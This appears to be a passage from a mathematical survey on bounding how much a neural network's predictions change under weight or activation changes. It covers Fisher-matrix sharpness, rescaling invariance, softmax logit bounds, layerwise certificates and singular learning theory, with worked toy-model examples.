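The same difficulty arises when the input changes instead of the weights. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) differentiates the log probability with respect to an input image and uses the largest eigenvalue of the resulting Fisher matrix to measure how much a small change to the image could alter a classifier's output. Pixel values give a more natural measure of distance than weights do, but the length of a change still depends on how the software scales the image before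 passing it to the network.

This dependence is appropriate when every weight is rounded to a grid of fixed spacing, because the rounding errors have a fixed absolute size and change the predictions more at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). But λ_max is a poor basis for comparing two networks, because a difference in λ_max may come entirely from the scale of their weights.

### Rescaled networks and flat minima

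Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) challenged that comparison in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They disputed a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data, which they trace to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997). On this view, training tends to find flat minima, where the loss changes little as the weights move, and flat minima generalise better than sharp ones.

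Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by α and dividing those of the next by α therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged on every input. But it changes the Hessian of the loss from H to DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/α for the first layer's weights and α for the second's. Dinh and colleagues use this to prove that at any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, some α makes the largest eigenvalue as large as one likes. Any such minimum that generalises well can therefore be rescaled into an arbitrarily sharp one that generalises equally well. In deeper networks, rescaling several layers can enlarge many eigenvalues at once.

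F follows the same rule, F → DFD, and model B is the smallest example of it, with α = 10 leading from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows that multiplying a layer's weights by a constant divides the largest Hessian eigenvalue of that layer by the constant squared. In model B, multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 cuts the Fisher information for a from 1 to 0.01 and raises the information for b from 1 to 100. Rescaling can increase the overall λ_max, which is a² + b², without limit, but cannot reduce it below 2|ab|. For a mean of 1, the smallest possible value is 2, at (1, 1).

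Despite the paper by Dinh and colleagues, ½ r √λ_max still limits the effect of a step of length r from any given parameter value, to leading order. But λ_max cannot be read as a property of the function that the network computes. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that this problem often arises when researchers compare the sharpness of models trained with different optimisers.

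### Measures that survive rescaling

Several groups replied with measures that rescaling leaves alone. Model B shows what each one does:

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| λ_max of F | 2 | 100.01 |
| λ_max for relative weight changes | 2 | 2 |
| Fisher–Rao norm squared, θᵀFθ | 4 | 4 |
| Largest quadratic estimate when δᵀFδ ≤ ρ² | ½ρ² | ½ρ² |

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, changed the shape of the ball. In their simplest version, each weight's change is measured relative to the weight's size, so the condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ becomes Σᵢ (δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ². They prove that any rescaling that preserves the loss also preserves the worst loss inside this region. Applied to F, this gives a bound of ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of TFT, where T is the diagonal matrix of absolute weights. This is the most useful of the replies for predictions, because some real changes are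 proportional to the weights, such as rounding to a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. But the relative region allows no change to a weight of exactly zero, and Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to every weight's scale for numerical stability, which weakens the invariance slightly.

*Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (Liang, Poggio and colleagues, 2017) introduces the Fisher–Rao norm, which puts the parameter vector itself into the quadratic form. The paper proves that two ReLU networks without bias terms have the same norm if they compute the same function. As a bound, the norm covers only the direction in which every weight grows by the same fraction ε. The KL divergence is then about ½ε²θᵀFθ, so a uniform 1% increase gives about 0.0002 nats at either point of model B. A change that raises some weights and lowers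 others can produce a larger or smaller divergence, which the norm does not bound.

*Relative flatness* instead corrects the curvature. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) multiplies the Hessian of a chosen layer by scalar products of the layer's weights, so that a factor α² from the weights cancels a factor 1/α² from the curvature.

Fisher SAM is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low throughout a neighbourhood. *Monge SAM* (2025) describes it as replacing the Euclidean ball with the region δᵀFδ ≤ ρ². Changing coordinates does not affect this region, but using it to bound predictions is circular, because it limits the quadratic estimate to ½ρ² by definition. λ_max drops out, along with any link to the size of the weight change. The region is also unbounded when F is singular. In model B at (1, 1), the step (2, −2) has δᵀFδ = 0, so it lies inside the region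 for every ρ, yet it moves the mean from 1 to −3, a KL divergence of 8 nats. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that F is singular in networks with more parameters than their predictions need. The usual remedy, adding a small multiple of the identity to F, makes the region finite but also makes it depend on the choice of coordinates again.

Modern networks also have symmetries other than layer-by-layer rescaling. In a transformer, attention scores depend on products of query and key vectors, so applying an invertible matrix to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys leaves the output unchanged. Scaling each weight by its own size does not correct for this symmetry, because it mixes weights together. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work that treats all equivalent parameter settings as a single point for this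 reason.

Most experiments on these measures test whether sharpness predicts the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and on its training data. That is a separate question from how much its predictions can change. In image-classification runs by Kwon and colleagues, the corrected, relative version of sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the gap, compared with 0.17 for ordinary sharpness. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested corrected measures more widely, on transformers and convolutional networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned models, and found little correlation. Sharpness correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases sharper models did better on data unlike their training data.

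Kim and colleagues obtained a rank correlation of 0.37 for their worst-case KL divergence on a larger network, compared with −0.12 for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ_max. Invariance to rescaling cannot explain the difference, because they take the worst case over a Euclidean ball, so rescaling the layers of a ReLU network would change their measure as well as λ_max.

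## When does the bound hold over a whole neighbourhood?

The bounds ½ λ_max r² on KL divergence and ½ r √λ_max on TV use the Fisher matrix F at one parameter value, so they hold only to leading order. To hold for every parameter change of length up to r, a bound must also account for how F varies between the old and new parameters. For TV, it is enough to know the largest eigenvalue of F along the line between them. For KL divergence that is not enough in general, but it is for some models, including softmax models whose logits are linear in their parameters.

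### Following F along the path

Move the parameters along the line θ + tδ, with t running from 0 to 1, and let P_t(A) be the probability of an event A at each point. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument of the previous section works at every t, so

|dP_t(A)/dt| ≤ √(P_t(A)(1 − P_t(A))) · √(δᵀF(θ + tδ)δ) ≤ ½ √(δᵀF(θ + tδ)δ).

Integrating over t and choosing the event whose probability changes most gives the path bound:

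TV ≤ ½ ∫₀¹ √(δᵀF(θ + tδ)δ) dt ≤ ½ r √Λ,

where Λ is the largest value of λ_max anywhere on the line. This is the earlier formula with Λ in place of λ_max, and it is exact at any distance. If F is an average over inputs, the bound covers the average TV. The argument uses only first derivatives, so it also survives the kinks of a ReLU network, provided the line crosses them at separate points.

The path bound can capture changes that the Fisher matrix at the starting point misses. In model B at (1, 1), the quadratic estimate for the step (0.2, −0.2) is zero. But F changes along the way, and √(δᵀF(θ + tδ)δ) equals 0.08t, so the path bound is 0.02. The mean moves from 1 to 0.96, which gives a true TV of 0.016.

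If we know only the length r of the change, Λ must cover every point within distance r. One way to control it is to assume that F is Lipschitz, meaning that no eigenvalue of F(θ′) − F(θ) exceeds L‖θ′ − θ‖ in size. At distance tr from the start, the largest eigenvalue is then at most λ_max + Ltr. Since the square root is concave, the integral gives

TV ≤ ½ r √(λ_max + ½Lr).

In the worked example from the previous section, where λ_max = 100 and r = 0.01, the limit on TV rises from 0.050 to 0.051 if L is 1,000 and to 0.122 if L is 100,000. The starting eigenvalue is a safe guide only when r is much smaller than λ_max/L.

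The bound for Model B requires no assumption about L, because √λ_max is the length of the vector θ = (a, b), which can grow by at most r over a step of length r. The bound becomes ½ r(‖θ‖ + ½r). At θ = (2, 1) with r = 0.1 this is 0.114, compared with 0.112 from the starting eigenvalue alone. A step of length 0.1 along the top eigenvector produces a TV of 0.091.

### Hellinger and Fisher–Rao distance

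The integral in the path bound is a length, and it has a geometric meaning. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, so every distribution is a point on a unit sphere. The Hellinger distance H is the straight-line distance between two such points:

H² = Σ_y (√P(y) − √Q(y))².

The Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the shortest path between the two points that stays inside the model's family of distributions, where ½√(δᵀFδ) is the length of a small step. Mielke shows that the Fisher–Rao distance is never smaller than the Hellinger distance, and that TV lies between ½H² and H. Together these give

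TV ≤ H ≤ Fisher–Rao distance ≤ ½ ∫₀¹ √(δᵀF(θ + tδ)δ) dt,

which is a second proof of the path bound. Mielke traces the Hellinger distance to Kakutani, who defined it in 1948 and named it in honour of Hellinger's work of 1907 and 1909, and traces the Fisher–Rao distance to Rao's 1945 paper. Authors sometimes use the names interchangeably. The two distances do coincide if the family contains all measures, including those whose total is not 1, because the straight line between two points on the sphere is then a permitted path. Probability distributions have to stay on the sphere, so even the family of all of them has a longer distance, the arc 2 arcsin(H/2).

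Unlike λ_max and r, the Fisher–Rao distance does not depend on how the model is parameterised. The straight line from θ to θ + δ changes with the parameterisation, and its Fisher–Rao length can be much greater than the distance between its endpoints. In model B, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make identical predictions, and the curve ab = 1 joins them with length zero. Along the straight line between them, the mean rises from 1 to 3.0 and returns to 1. This gives a path bound of 2.0, which is useless because TV never exceeds 1.

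The sphere also gives a sharper bound for rare events. Write ℓ for the path bound, ½∫₀¹√(δᵀF(θ + tδ)δ) dt. Keeping the factor √(P_t(A)(1 − P_t(A))) in the derivation, where the path bound replaces it by ½, gives

|arcsin √P_new(A) − arcsin √P_old(A)| ≤ ℓ.

With ℓ = 0.05, an event's probability can rise from 1% to at most 2.24%, whereas the plain path bound would allow 6%. The same inequality gives TV ≤ sin ℓ for ℓ ≤ π/2, so if the path is shorter than π/2, the model's starting and ending distributions must have some outputs in common.

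### Why Λ does not bound KL divergence

It is tempting to put Λ into the other formula as well and conclude that KL ≤ ½Λr². This is false in general. Consider a model that answers yes with probability p = sin²φ, where φ is its only parameter. The derivative of p is 2 sin φ cos φ, so the Fisher information is

F = (2 sin φ cos φ)² / (sin²φ cos²φ) = 4

at every φ. Moving from φ = π/4, where p = ½, to φ = 0, where p = 0, is a step of length 0.785, and ½Λr² is 1.23 nats. But the old model says yes half the time and the new one never does, so the KL divergence is infinite. The problem begins well before that endpoint. At φ = 0.1, where p is about 0.01, the true divergence is 1.62 nats and the formula gives 0.94. The path bound has no such trouble, since the true TV at φ = 0 is 0.5 and the bound is 0.785.

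Taylor's formula with an integral remainder explains the failure. For one input it gives

KL(old‖new) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · δᵀE_old[−H_y(θ + tδ)]δ dt,

where H_y is the Hessian of the log probability of output y, as before. The curvature comes from the point θ + tδ, but the average over outputs still uses the old probabilities. F(θ + tδ) averages the same curvature with the probabilities at θ + tδ. The two agree at t = 0 and can separate afterwards. In the example, a yes has curvature 2/sin²φ, which becomes enormous as φ approaches 0. In F it has weight sin²φ, so its contribution stays at 2. In the KL divergence it keeps its old weight of ½.

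### Natural parameters

The weights stop mattering if every output has the same curvature. This happens in exponential families, models of the form

log p(y | θ) = h(y) + s(y)·θ − ψ(θ),

where h and s are fixed functions of the output and ψ makes the probabilities sum to one. A parameter that enters in this way is called a natural parameter. The second derivative of log p is −∇²ψ(θ) for every y, so ∇²ψ is the Fisher matrix, and

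KL(old‖new) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · δᵀF(θ + tδ)δ dt ≤ ½Λr².

In natural parameters, the bound holds at any distance. Khribch and Alquier (2026) prove this in *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* using the Lipschitz constant of ψ's gradient, which is an upper limit on the same curvature. For a yes-or-no model, the constant is ¼. For Poisson distributions, which describe counts, the curvature, e^θ, has no upper limit, so the constant depends on the largest θ allowed.

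A logit is a natural parameter, so model A satisfies KL ≤ δ²/8 from any starting point. Moving θ from 3 to 0 changes the probability of yes from 95% to 50%. The KL divergence is 0.50 nats, and the bound is 1.13. The quadratic estimate at θ = 3 is only 0.20, because F is small there and grows as θ approaches 0.

Khribch and Alquier also prove that, for smooth models with one parameter, natural or not, the KL divergence differs from the quadratic estimate by at most μ|δ|³/6, where μ combines bounds on the first three derivatives of log p across a neighbourhood. In the sin²φ model, these derivatives grow without limit as φ approaches 0, so no finite μ covers a neighbourhood that reaches 0. Even where μ is finite, the bound can be very loose. For model A, μ is at most about 1.35. For a step of 0.5 from θ = 0, the bound on the difference is 0.028 nats, nearly as large as the quadratic estimate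 of 0.031, while the actual difference is 0.0003.

### Softmax bounds from the change in logits

For a softmax model, the logits are natural parameters for each input, so a limit on how far they move gives a limit on KL divergence. Let Δz be the vector of logit changes and ρ its range, the largest entry minus the smallest. The exact formula from the section on quadratic growth is

KL(old‖new) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_{q_t}(Δz) dt,

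where q_t is the distribution after a fraction t of the logit change. A quantity that lies in an interval of width ρ has variance at most ρ²/4, whatever its distribution. Since ∫(1 − t)dt is ½,

KL ≤ ρ²/8.

Two numbers that differ by ρ have squares summing to at least ρ²/2, so ρ² ≤ 2‖Δz‖² and therefore

KL ≤ ¼‖Δz‖².

Pinsker's inequality turns the range bound into TV ≤ ρ/4. If no logit moves up or down by more than 0.1, ρ is at most 0.2, so the KL divergence is at most 0.005 nats and the TV is at most 0.05. The KL bounds also hold for the reverse divergence, because its formula has t in place of 1 − t and both integrate to ½ over [0, 1].

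Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that softmax changes its output by at most half the change in its input, measured in any of the common ℓ_p norms. In the Euclidean norm this means that no eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ exceeds ½, which directly gives the bound ¼‖Δz‖². Earlier work usually assumed a constant of 1 instead of ½. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use that constant and get ½‖Δz‖², which is twice as large. They study changes to the hidden state just before a language model's output layer. Their bound holds for both the true divergence and the quadratic estimate, and they point out that neither of these is always larger than the other.

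For large logit changes (ρ > 8), the linear bound KL ≤ ρ is tighter than ρ²/8. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) proves the linear bound from the fact that the log ratio of old to new probability cannot exceed ρ for any output. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) combines quadratic and linear bounds as min(‖d‖²/4, √2‖d‖), where d is Δz minus its mean. It applies the result to attention scores, which a transformer also passes through softmax, and to how closely a compact weight update can reproduce a larger one.

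The change from quadratic to linear growth matters when averaging over inputs. Suppose one input in a thousand has two equally likely outputs and a logit difference that changes by 40. The quadratic estimate of the divergence for that input is 200 nats, which adds 0.2 nats to the average. The true divergence is 19.3 nats, which adds 0.019 nats.

All these bounds ignore the starting probabilities, so they are loose when the model is confident. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* gives a bound for this case. If one output's logit exceeds every other by at least m, both before and after the change, then KL ≤ K(K − 1)ρ²e^(−m), where K is the number of outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this improves on ρ²/8 only if m exceeds about 24.

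The bound can be much tighter when one output stays very likely. If an output has probability at least 1 − ε under both the old and the new model, it has at least that probability at every point on the straight line between their logits, because the log probability of an output is a concave function of the logits. The variance of Δz is at most the average squared distance from that output's own logit change, which is at most ερ². The KL divergence between the two models is therefore at most ½ερ². With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1, this gives 0.005 nats, compared with 0.125 from ρ²/8.

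### How wrong the quadratic estimate can be

The same integral shows how far the true divergence can be from ½Var_p(Δz), the quadratic estimate in the logits. The derivative of Var_{q_t}(Δz) with respect to t is the third central moment of Δz under q_t. No entry of Δz is further than ρ from the mean, so that third moment is at most ρ times the variance. The variance can therefore grow or shrink by at most a factor e^(ρt):

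Var_p(Δz) · e^(−ρt) ≤ Var_{q_t}(Δz) ≤ Var_p(Δz) · e^(ρt).

Putting these limits into the integral gives

(ρ − 1 + e^(−ρ))/ρ² · Var_p(Δz) ≤ KL(old‖new) ≤ (e^ρ − 1 − ρ)/ρ² · Var_p(Δz),

which Conangla Planes proves for attention scores. Dividing by the quadratic estimate leaves factors that depend only on the range:

| Range ρ of the logit change | Lowest true KL ÷ estimate | Highest true KL ÷ estimate | Global bound ρ²/8 (nats) |
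|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.00125 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.19 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.44 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 3.57 | 1.125 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 11.4 | 3.125 |

Model A's move from θ = 3 to θ = 0 has ρ = 3. Given the estimate of 0.203 nats, the true divergence must therefore lie between 0.09 and 0.73 nats, and it is 0.50. The range of factors is wider for the reverse divergence, which puts more weight on the far end of the path. At ρ = 1, the reverse factors run from 0.53 to 2.

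A function whose third derivative is limited by its second in this way is called generalized self-concordant. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) cites a constant of √6 for the softmax function ψ when ‖Δz‖ measures the change. The argument above gives the smaller constant √2, since ρ ≤ √2‖Δz‖. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) has the two-output version, for problems in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses an action and sees a yes-or-no reward. If two logits are d apart, the average slope of the logistic function between them lies between (1 − e^(−d))/d and (e^d − 1)/d times its slope at the starting logit.

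Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) prove an additive error limit in *GIF*, and they checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. For any logit change, the divergence from new to old differs from the quadratic estimate by at most ⅔‖Δz‖³. Such a limit is not very informative when the estimate is itself small. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the logit of the last token rises by 0.5, the estimate is 0.020 nats and the limit allows an error of 0.083. The factors for the same direction of KL keep the true value, 0.0239, between 0.014 and 0.028.

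### The difficulty of bounding logits through many layers

The guarantees so far require a limit on the logit change or on Λ. In a deep network, both depend on how strongly the logits respond to the weights throughout the neighbourhood, so computing the Jacobian J only at the starting point is not enough. Since F = E_x[Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J] and the middle matrix has no eigenvalue above ½, Λ is at most half the largest value of E_x[‖J‖²] in the neighbourhood, where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector.

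If only the output layer changes, ½Λr² is a true bound. The logits are Wh plus a constant, where h is the hidden state entering that layer, so changing W by ΔW changes them by exactly ΔW·h. The weights are therefore natural parameters, and KL ≤ ¼‖ΔW‖²‖h‖² for each input.

Earlier layers are harder because a change in one layer alters the inputs of all the layers after it. Take a network of ReLU layers without bias terms and write ‖W_l‖ for the most that the weights of layer l can stretch a vector. Adding up the error one layer at a time gives

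‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖x‖ · [ Π_l (‖W_l‖ + ‖ΔW_l‖) − Π_l ‖W_l‖ ].

The layerwise bound is valid for any weight change, but it is calculated as if every layer stretches its input as much as it can and no errors cancel. In model B, the step (0.1, −0.1) from (1, 1) moves the mean by 0.01 because the two changes almost cancel, while the bound is 1.1 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.21.

The bound loosens multiplicatively with depth. Suppose a network has 30 layers that each stretch vectors by at most a factor of 2, and every layer's weights change by 1%. For an input of length 1, the bound on the logit change is about 370 million. The range bound guarantees a KL divergence below 0.005 nats only if the logit change is below about 0.2.

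*When Bits Break Recourse* (2026), a paper on rounding weights and activations, replaces the layers one at a time and writes the total logit change as the exact sum of the resulting differences. The looseness comes from then bounding how much each difference can grow through the remaining layers.

*T3C* (2026), a paper on compressing networks, estimates those growth factors instead of using worst-case limits. Its certificates are tighter as a result, but they can fail if an estimate is too low. Curvature can make the true change larger or smaller than a linear estimate, so leaving out second-order effects is not necessarily conservative, though the paper describes it that way.

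*SimCert* (2026) instead tracks the difference between the two networks directly, carrying bounds on the original network's values and on the gap between the original and compressed networks through each layer. Linear layers transform these bounds by ordinary matrix multiplication, which preserves relationships that a product of norms discards. ReLU units need an approximation, since an exact calculation would have to consider exponentially many combinations of active and inactive units. The method encloses each unit's behaviour in a simpler convex region, and the tightness of the final bound depends on how well those regions fit.

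Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, certify changes only to the output layer. They identify weights in that layer that can be set to zero or flipped in sign, in any permitted combination, without changing any prediction on a declared set of inputs. For two language models, they also use fresh text to bound the probability that such a combination changes a prediction on other inputs. They explain that checking each layer separately does not guarantee the behaviour of an ordinary network, because a layer that passes its check alone may receive different inputs once earlier layers have changed. The exception is a network with fixed routing that sends each input to a single expert, because the loss on that input then depends only on that expert.

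Štorek and colleagues extend their cubic bound through a whole language model by assuming the missing constant, K. They study how perturbing part of a prompt's embedding (its numerical representation) changes the model's prediction of the next token. They assume that, within some radius, the hidden state differs from its linear approximation by at most K times the squared size of the perturbation. The KL divergence then differs from its quadratic estimate by at most a constant times the cube of that size, and they give this constant explicitly in terms of K. The Lean proof covers this implication but does not establish K for any particular model, and they state that it does not verify any deployed system.

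### A validity radius for changes to activations

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, examine how far the quadratic estimate can be trusted when a hidden state changes and the weights stay fixed. This happens in activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden state during use to alter its behaviour. The matrix G in their estimate is the Fisher matrix with the hidden state h in place of the parameters.

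Their theorem takes a reference radius r₀ and a constant C such that, within r₀, the remainder is at most C‖δh‖³. It also restricts δh to a subspace on which every eigenvalue of G is at least m > 0. The quadratic estimate is then at least ½m‖δh‖². Comparing the two shows that the remainder is at most a fraction η of the estimate whenever

‖δh‖ ≤ min( r₀, ηm / (2C) ).

Wang and colleagues computed this radius on small synthetic softmax models of three sizes, with 300 cases each, where they could calculate every quantity exactly. The median steering step was 1,183, 82 and 288 times the radius. The median cosine between the direction computed from G and the true direction of least KL divergence was still at least 0.997. A step far outside the radius can therefore point in nearly the right direction, even though the theorem no longer guarantees the estimate of its size in nats.

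The radius is small partly because it protects the estimate in every direction of the subspace, including those where the estimate is nearly zero. An upper limit on KL divergence needs less. To guarantee KL ≤ (1 + η) · ½λ_max r² for all changes up to length r, it is enough that Cr³ is at most η · ½λ_max r², which gives

r ≤ min( r₀, ηλ_max / (2C) ).

The second radius does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue of G. Wang and colleagues measured the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 768 numbers in each hidden state, and found medians of 50 to 95 million, depending on the layer. The second radius could therefore be larger than the first by up to that factor, if r₀ allows it.

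Both radii still require C, and for a real network C depends on how the layers above the change behave throughout the neighbourhood. Wang and colleagues also show that each layer can multiply the largest eigenvalue of G by at most the square of the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Transformer layers add their output to their input, so if the added part never multiplies a vector's length by more than 0.1, each layer contributes at most a factor of 1.1². Over 30 layers, the largest eigenvalue can grow about 300-fold. This bound is far tighter than the product of weight norms in the earlier example, but it limits Λ only if the 0.1 holds at every point of the neighbourhood, and it still ignores cancellation between layers.

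## Which parameter changes make the local estimate fail?

The quadratic estimate ½ δᵀFδ uses only the Fisher matrix F at the old parameters, so it falls far short of the true KL divergence when F is small there but large further along the path to the new parameters. This happens when the model starts out nearly certain of its answers, when it starts at certain singular points, and when its behaviour changes abruptly along the path. If the model's probabilities do not vary smoothly with its parameters, the estimate can fail even for arbitrarily small changes.

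### Confident predictions

At θ = −6, model A gives yes a probability of 0.25%, and its Fisher information p(1 − p) is only 0.0025. Larger and larger steps from there towards θ = 0 give these divergences:

| δ | New probability of yes | Quadratic estimate (nats) | True KL (nats) | True KL ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.0012 | 0.0018 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.0049 | 0.0107 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 11.9% | 0.020 | 0.115 | 5.8 |
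| 6 | 50% | 0.044 | 0.676 | 15 |

While "yes" remains rare, F is close to p, which grows by a factor of nearly e for each unit increase in θ. By the end of the longest step, F is a hundred times its starting value. In the opposite direction, from θ = 0 to θ = −6, the estimate is too high, at 4.5 nats against a true divergence of 2.3. In model A, the dangerous errors, where the estimate is too low, therefore come from confident starting points.

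Multiplying the estimate by a constant safety factor does not make it a reliable upper bound. For a move from θ = −10 to 0, the estimate is 0.0023 nats, while the true divergence is 0.693 nats, about 300 times larger. The softmax limits from the previous section cover these cases because they depend on the range of the logit change. For a range of 6, they limit the true divergence to at most 22 times the estimate, so model A's factor of 15 is not far from the worst case.

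The local formula for total variation (TV) also fails. For a step of 6 from θ = −6 to θ = 0, ½ r √λ_max is 0.15, but the true TV is 0.50. The path bound, ½∫√(p(1 − p)) dθ, still holds. With p = sin²φ, it equals the change in φ, which is π/4 − arcsin √0.0025, or 0.74. The sharper arcsine form of the bound is exact in this model and limits the probability of yes to 50%, its true value.

A small change in a weight can move a logit by 6, because the weight multiplies its input. If model A's logit were 100 times a weight, changing that weight by 0.06 would be enough.

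Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, attribute a failure of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to small Fisher values. EWC is a method for training a network on a series of tasks while preserving its ability at the earlier ones. After each task it computes a Fisher value Fᵢ for every weight, and during the next task it adds a penalty proportional to Σᵢ Fᵢδᵢ², which is the quadratic estimate without the off-diagonal entries of F. If the network classifies its old training data correctly and with near certainty, the Fisher values are close to zero, and the penalty barely restrains the weights those answers depend on.

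Liu and Chang analyse values computed from the labels in the data, so these values belong to the empirical Fisher. As the model's probability p for the correct class approaches 1, the empirical Fisher vanishes even faster than the Fisher matrix. For the output weights of the correct class, the Fisher matrix contains the factor p(1 − p) and the empirical Fisher contains (1 − p)². At p = 0.99 these are 0.0099 and 0.0001.

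They fix this by reversing the sign of every logit while computing the importance of the weights, which keeps the importance values large for confident, correct predictions. They trained a network on four vision-and-language tasks in turn. By the end of the fourth task, the network had lost 91% of its accuracy gain on the second with ordinary EWC, but 27% with reversed logits. It learned each new task about equally well with either method. The values computed from reversed logits are not a Fisher matrix, so the new penalty does not estimate a KL divergence. The small Fisher values were correct near the old weights, but training on a new task moves the weights a long way, to where those values no longer hold.

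### Singular points

At a = b = 0, model B's Fisher matrix F is zero, so the quadratic estimate is zero for every step. But a step to (a, b) moves the predicted mean from 0 to ab, and the true divergence is ½a²b². A step to (1, 1) gives a divergence of 0.5 nats and a TV of 0.38. The path bound on TV is ½|ab|, or 0.5 for this step, and it isn't zero because F is non-zero along the line except at the origin.

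Near the origin, the divergence grows with the fourth power of the step length, so doubling a step multiplies the divergence by 16. With greater depth, the divergence stays small for larger steps and then rises more steeply. If the mean is a product of ten weights that all move from zero to t, the divergence is ½t²⁰. That is 0.0000005 nats at t = 0.5, 0.5 nats at t = 1 and 19 nats at t = 1.2.

The worst-case bound ½ λ_max r² can hold for small steps even when the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue. Model B's Fisher matrix is singular at (1, 1), where the step (s, −s) has an estimate of zero and a true divergence of ½s⁴. But the sensitive direction makes λ_max equal to 2 there, and the step has squared length 2s², so the worst-case bound is 2s². This exceeds the true divergence until s reaches 2. The bound fails at the origin because no direction is sensitive there, so λ_max and the bound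 are both zero.

### Why neural networks have singular points

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls a model regular if different parameter values always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues at any parameter value, and singular otherwise. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe founded, studies singular models. According to Watanabe, a model with hierarchical layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules is singular, and neural networks are one example.

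Suppose a hidden unit adds a·g(bx) to a network's output, where x is the input, g is a fixed function, and a and b are weights. If a = 0, changing b doesn't affect the predictions. If two units have the same b, the predictions depend only on the sum of their a's. A network's weights can therefore change in ways that leave its predictions the same whenever it has more units than its current function requires.

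*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei et al., 2020) shows that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network with Gaussian output noise is singular at every non-trivial setting of the weights. This is because rescaling the layers gives a curve of weights with identical predictions through each such setting, and the Fisher form is zero in the direction of the curve.

The more troublesome points are those where sets of equivalent weights meet. In model B, the parameters that predict a mean of 0 form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. Watanabe notes that the KL divergence near singularities cannot in general be approximated by any quadratic form, and gives the example of a small network with three parameters and the divergence

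K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

At the origin, the only quadratic term is c². Along the surface c = −ab, the first bracket vanishes, leaving a²b⁴, which is sixth order.

The Fisher matrix near a singular point still reflects this growth. Shirodkar (2026) proves in *Dead Directions* that, under certain conditions, if the divergence grows like t²ᵏ with the distance t from the singular point, the Fisher form in the insensitive direction grows like t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. Model B shows this pattern along a = b = t, where the divergence is ½t⁴ and the Fisher form in the direction (1, 1)/√2 is 2t². Computing F at a few small distances from the singular point can therefore distinguish a direction in which predictions never change from one in which they change slowly at first.

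### What the local learning coefficient measures

We cannot make that distinction from the eigenvalues at a single point. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) makes the same criticism of the Hessian of the loss. Flat directions don't affect its largest eigenvalue or its trace. Its rank shows how many directions are flat to second order, but it is the same whether the loss grows at fourth order along them or never changes.

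Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, propose a measure that does take the order of growth into account. Start from a minimum of the loss, or of the KL divergence from a fixed model. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter values at which this quantity is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^γ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where C is a constant. The exponent γ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A regular model with d parameters has γ = d/2 and m = 1. Singular models can have a smaller γ, which means that the region of nearly unchanged predictions shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens.

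For a divergence that is a product of even powers, such as w₁²w₂⁴, γ is the smallest of the reciprocals of the powers, here ¼, and m is the number of factors that attain it. Model B's a²b² at the origin therefore has γ = ½ and m = 2. To see what this means, take the square in which a and b both lie between −1 and 1, and compare model B with a regular model whose divergence is ½(a² + b²):

| Tolerance (nats) | Share of the square within tolerance, model B | Share of the square within tolerance, regular model |
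|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 33% | 0.8% |
| 0.00005 | 5.6% | 0.008% |

Other singularities need a change of variables that turns the divergence into such a product. A theorem of Hironaka guarantees that one exists, but Shirodkar notes that finding it is impractical for a typical neural network. Watanabe finds one by hand for his three-parameter network, and γ is 0.75, whereas a regular three-parameter model would have 1.5.

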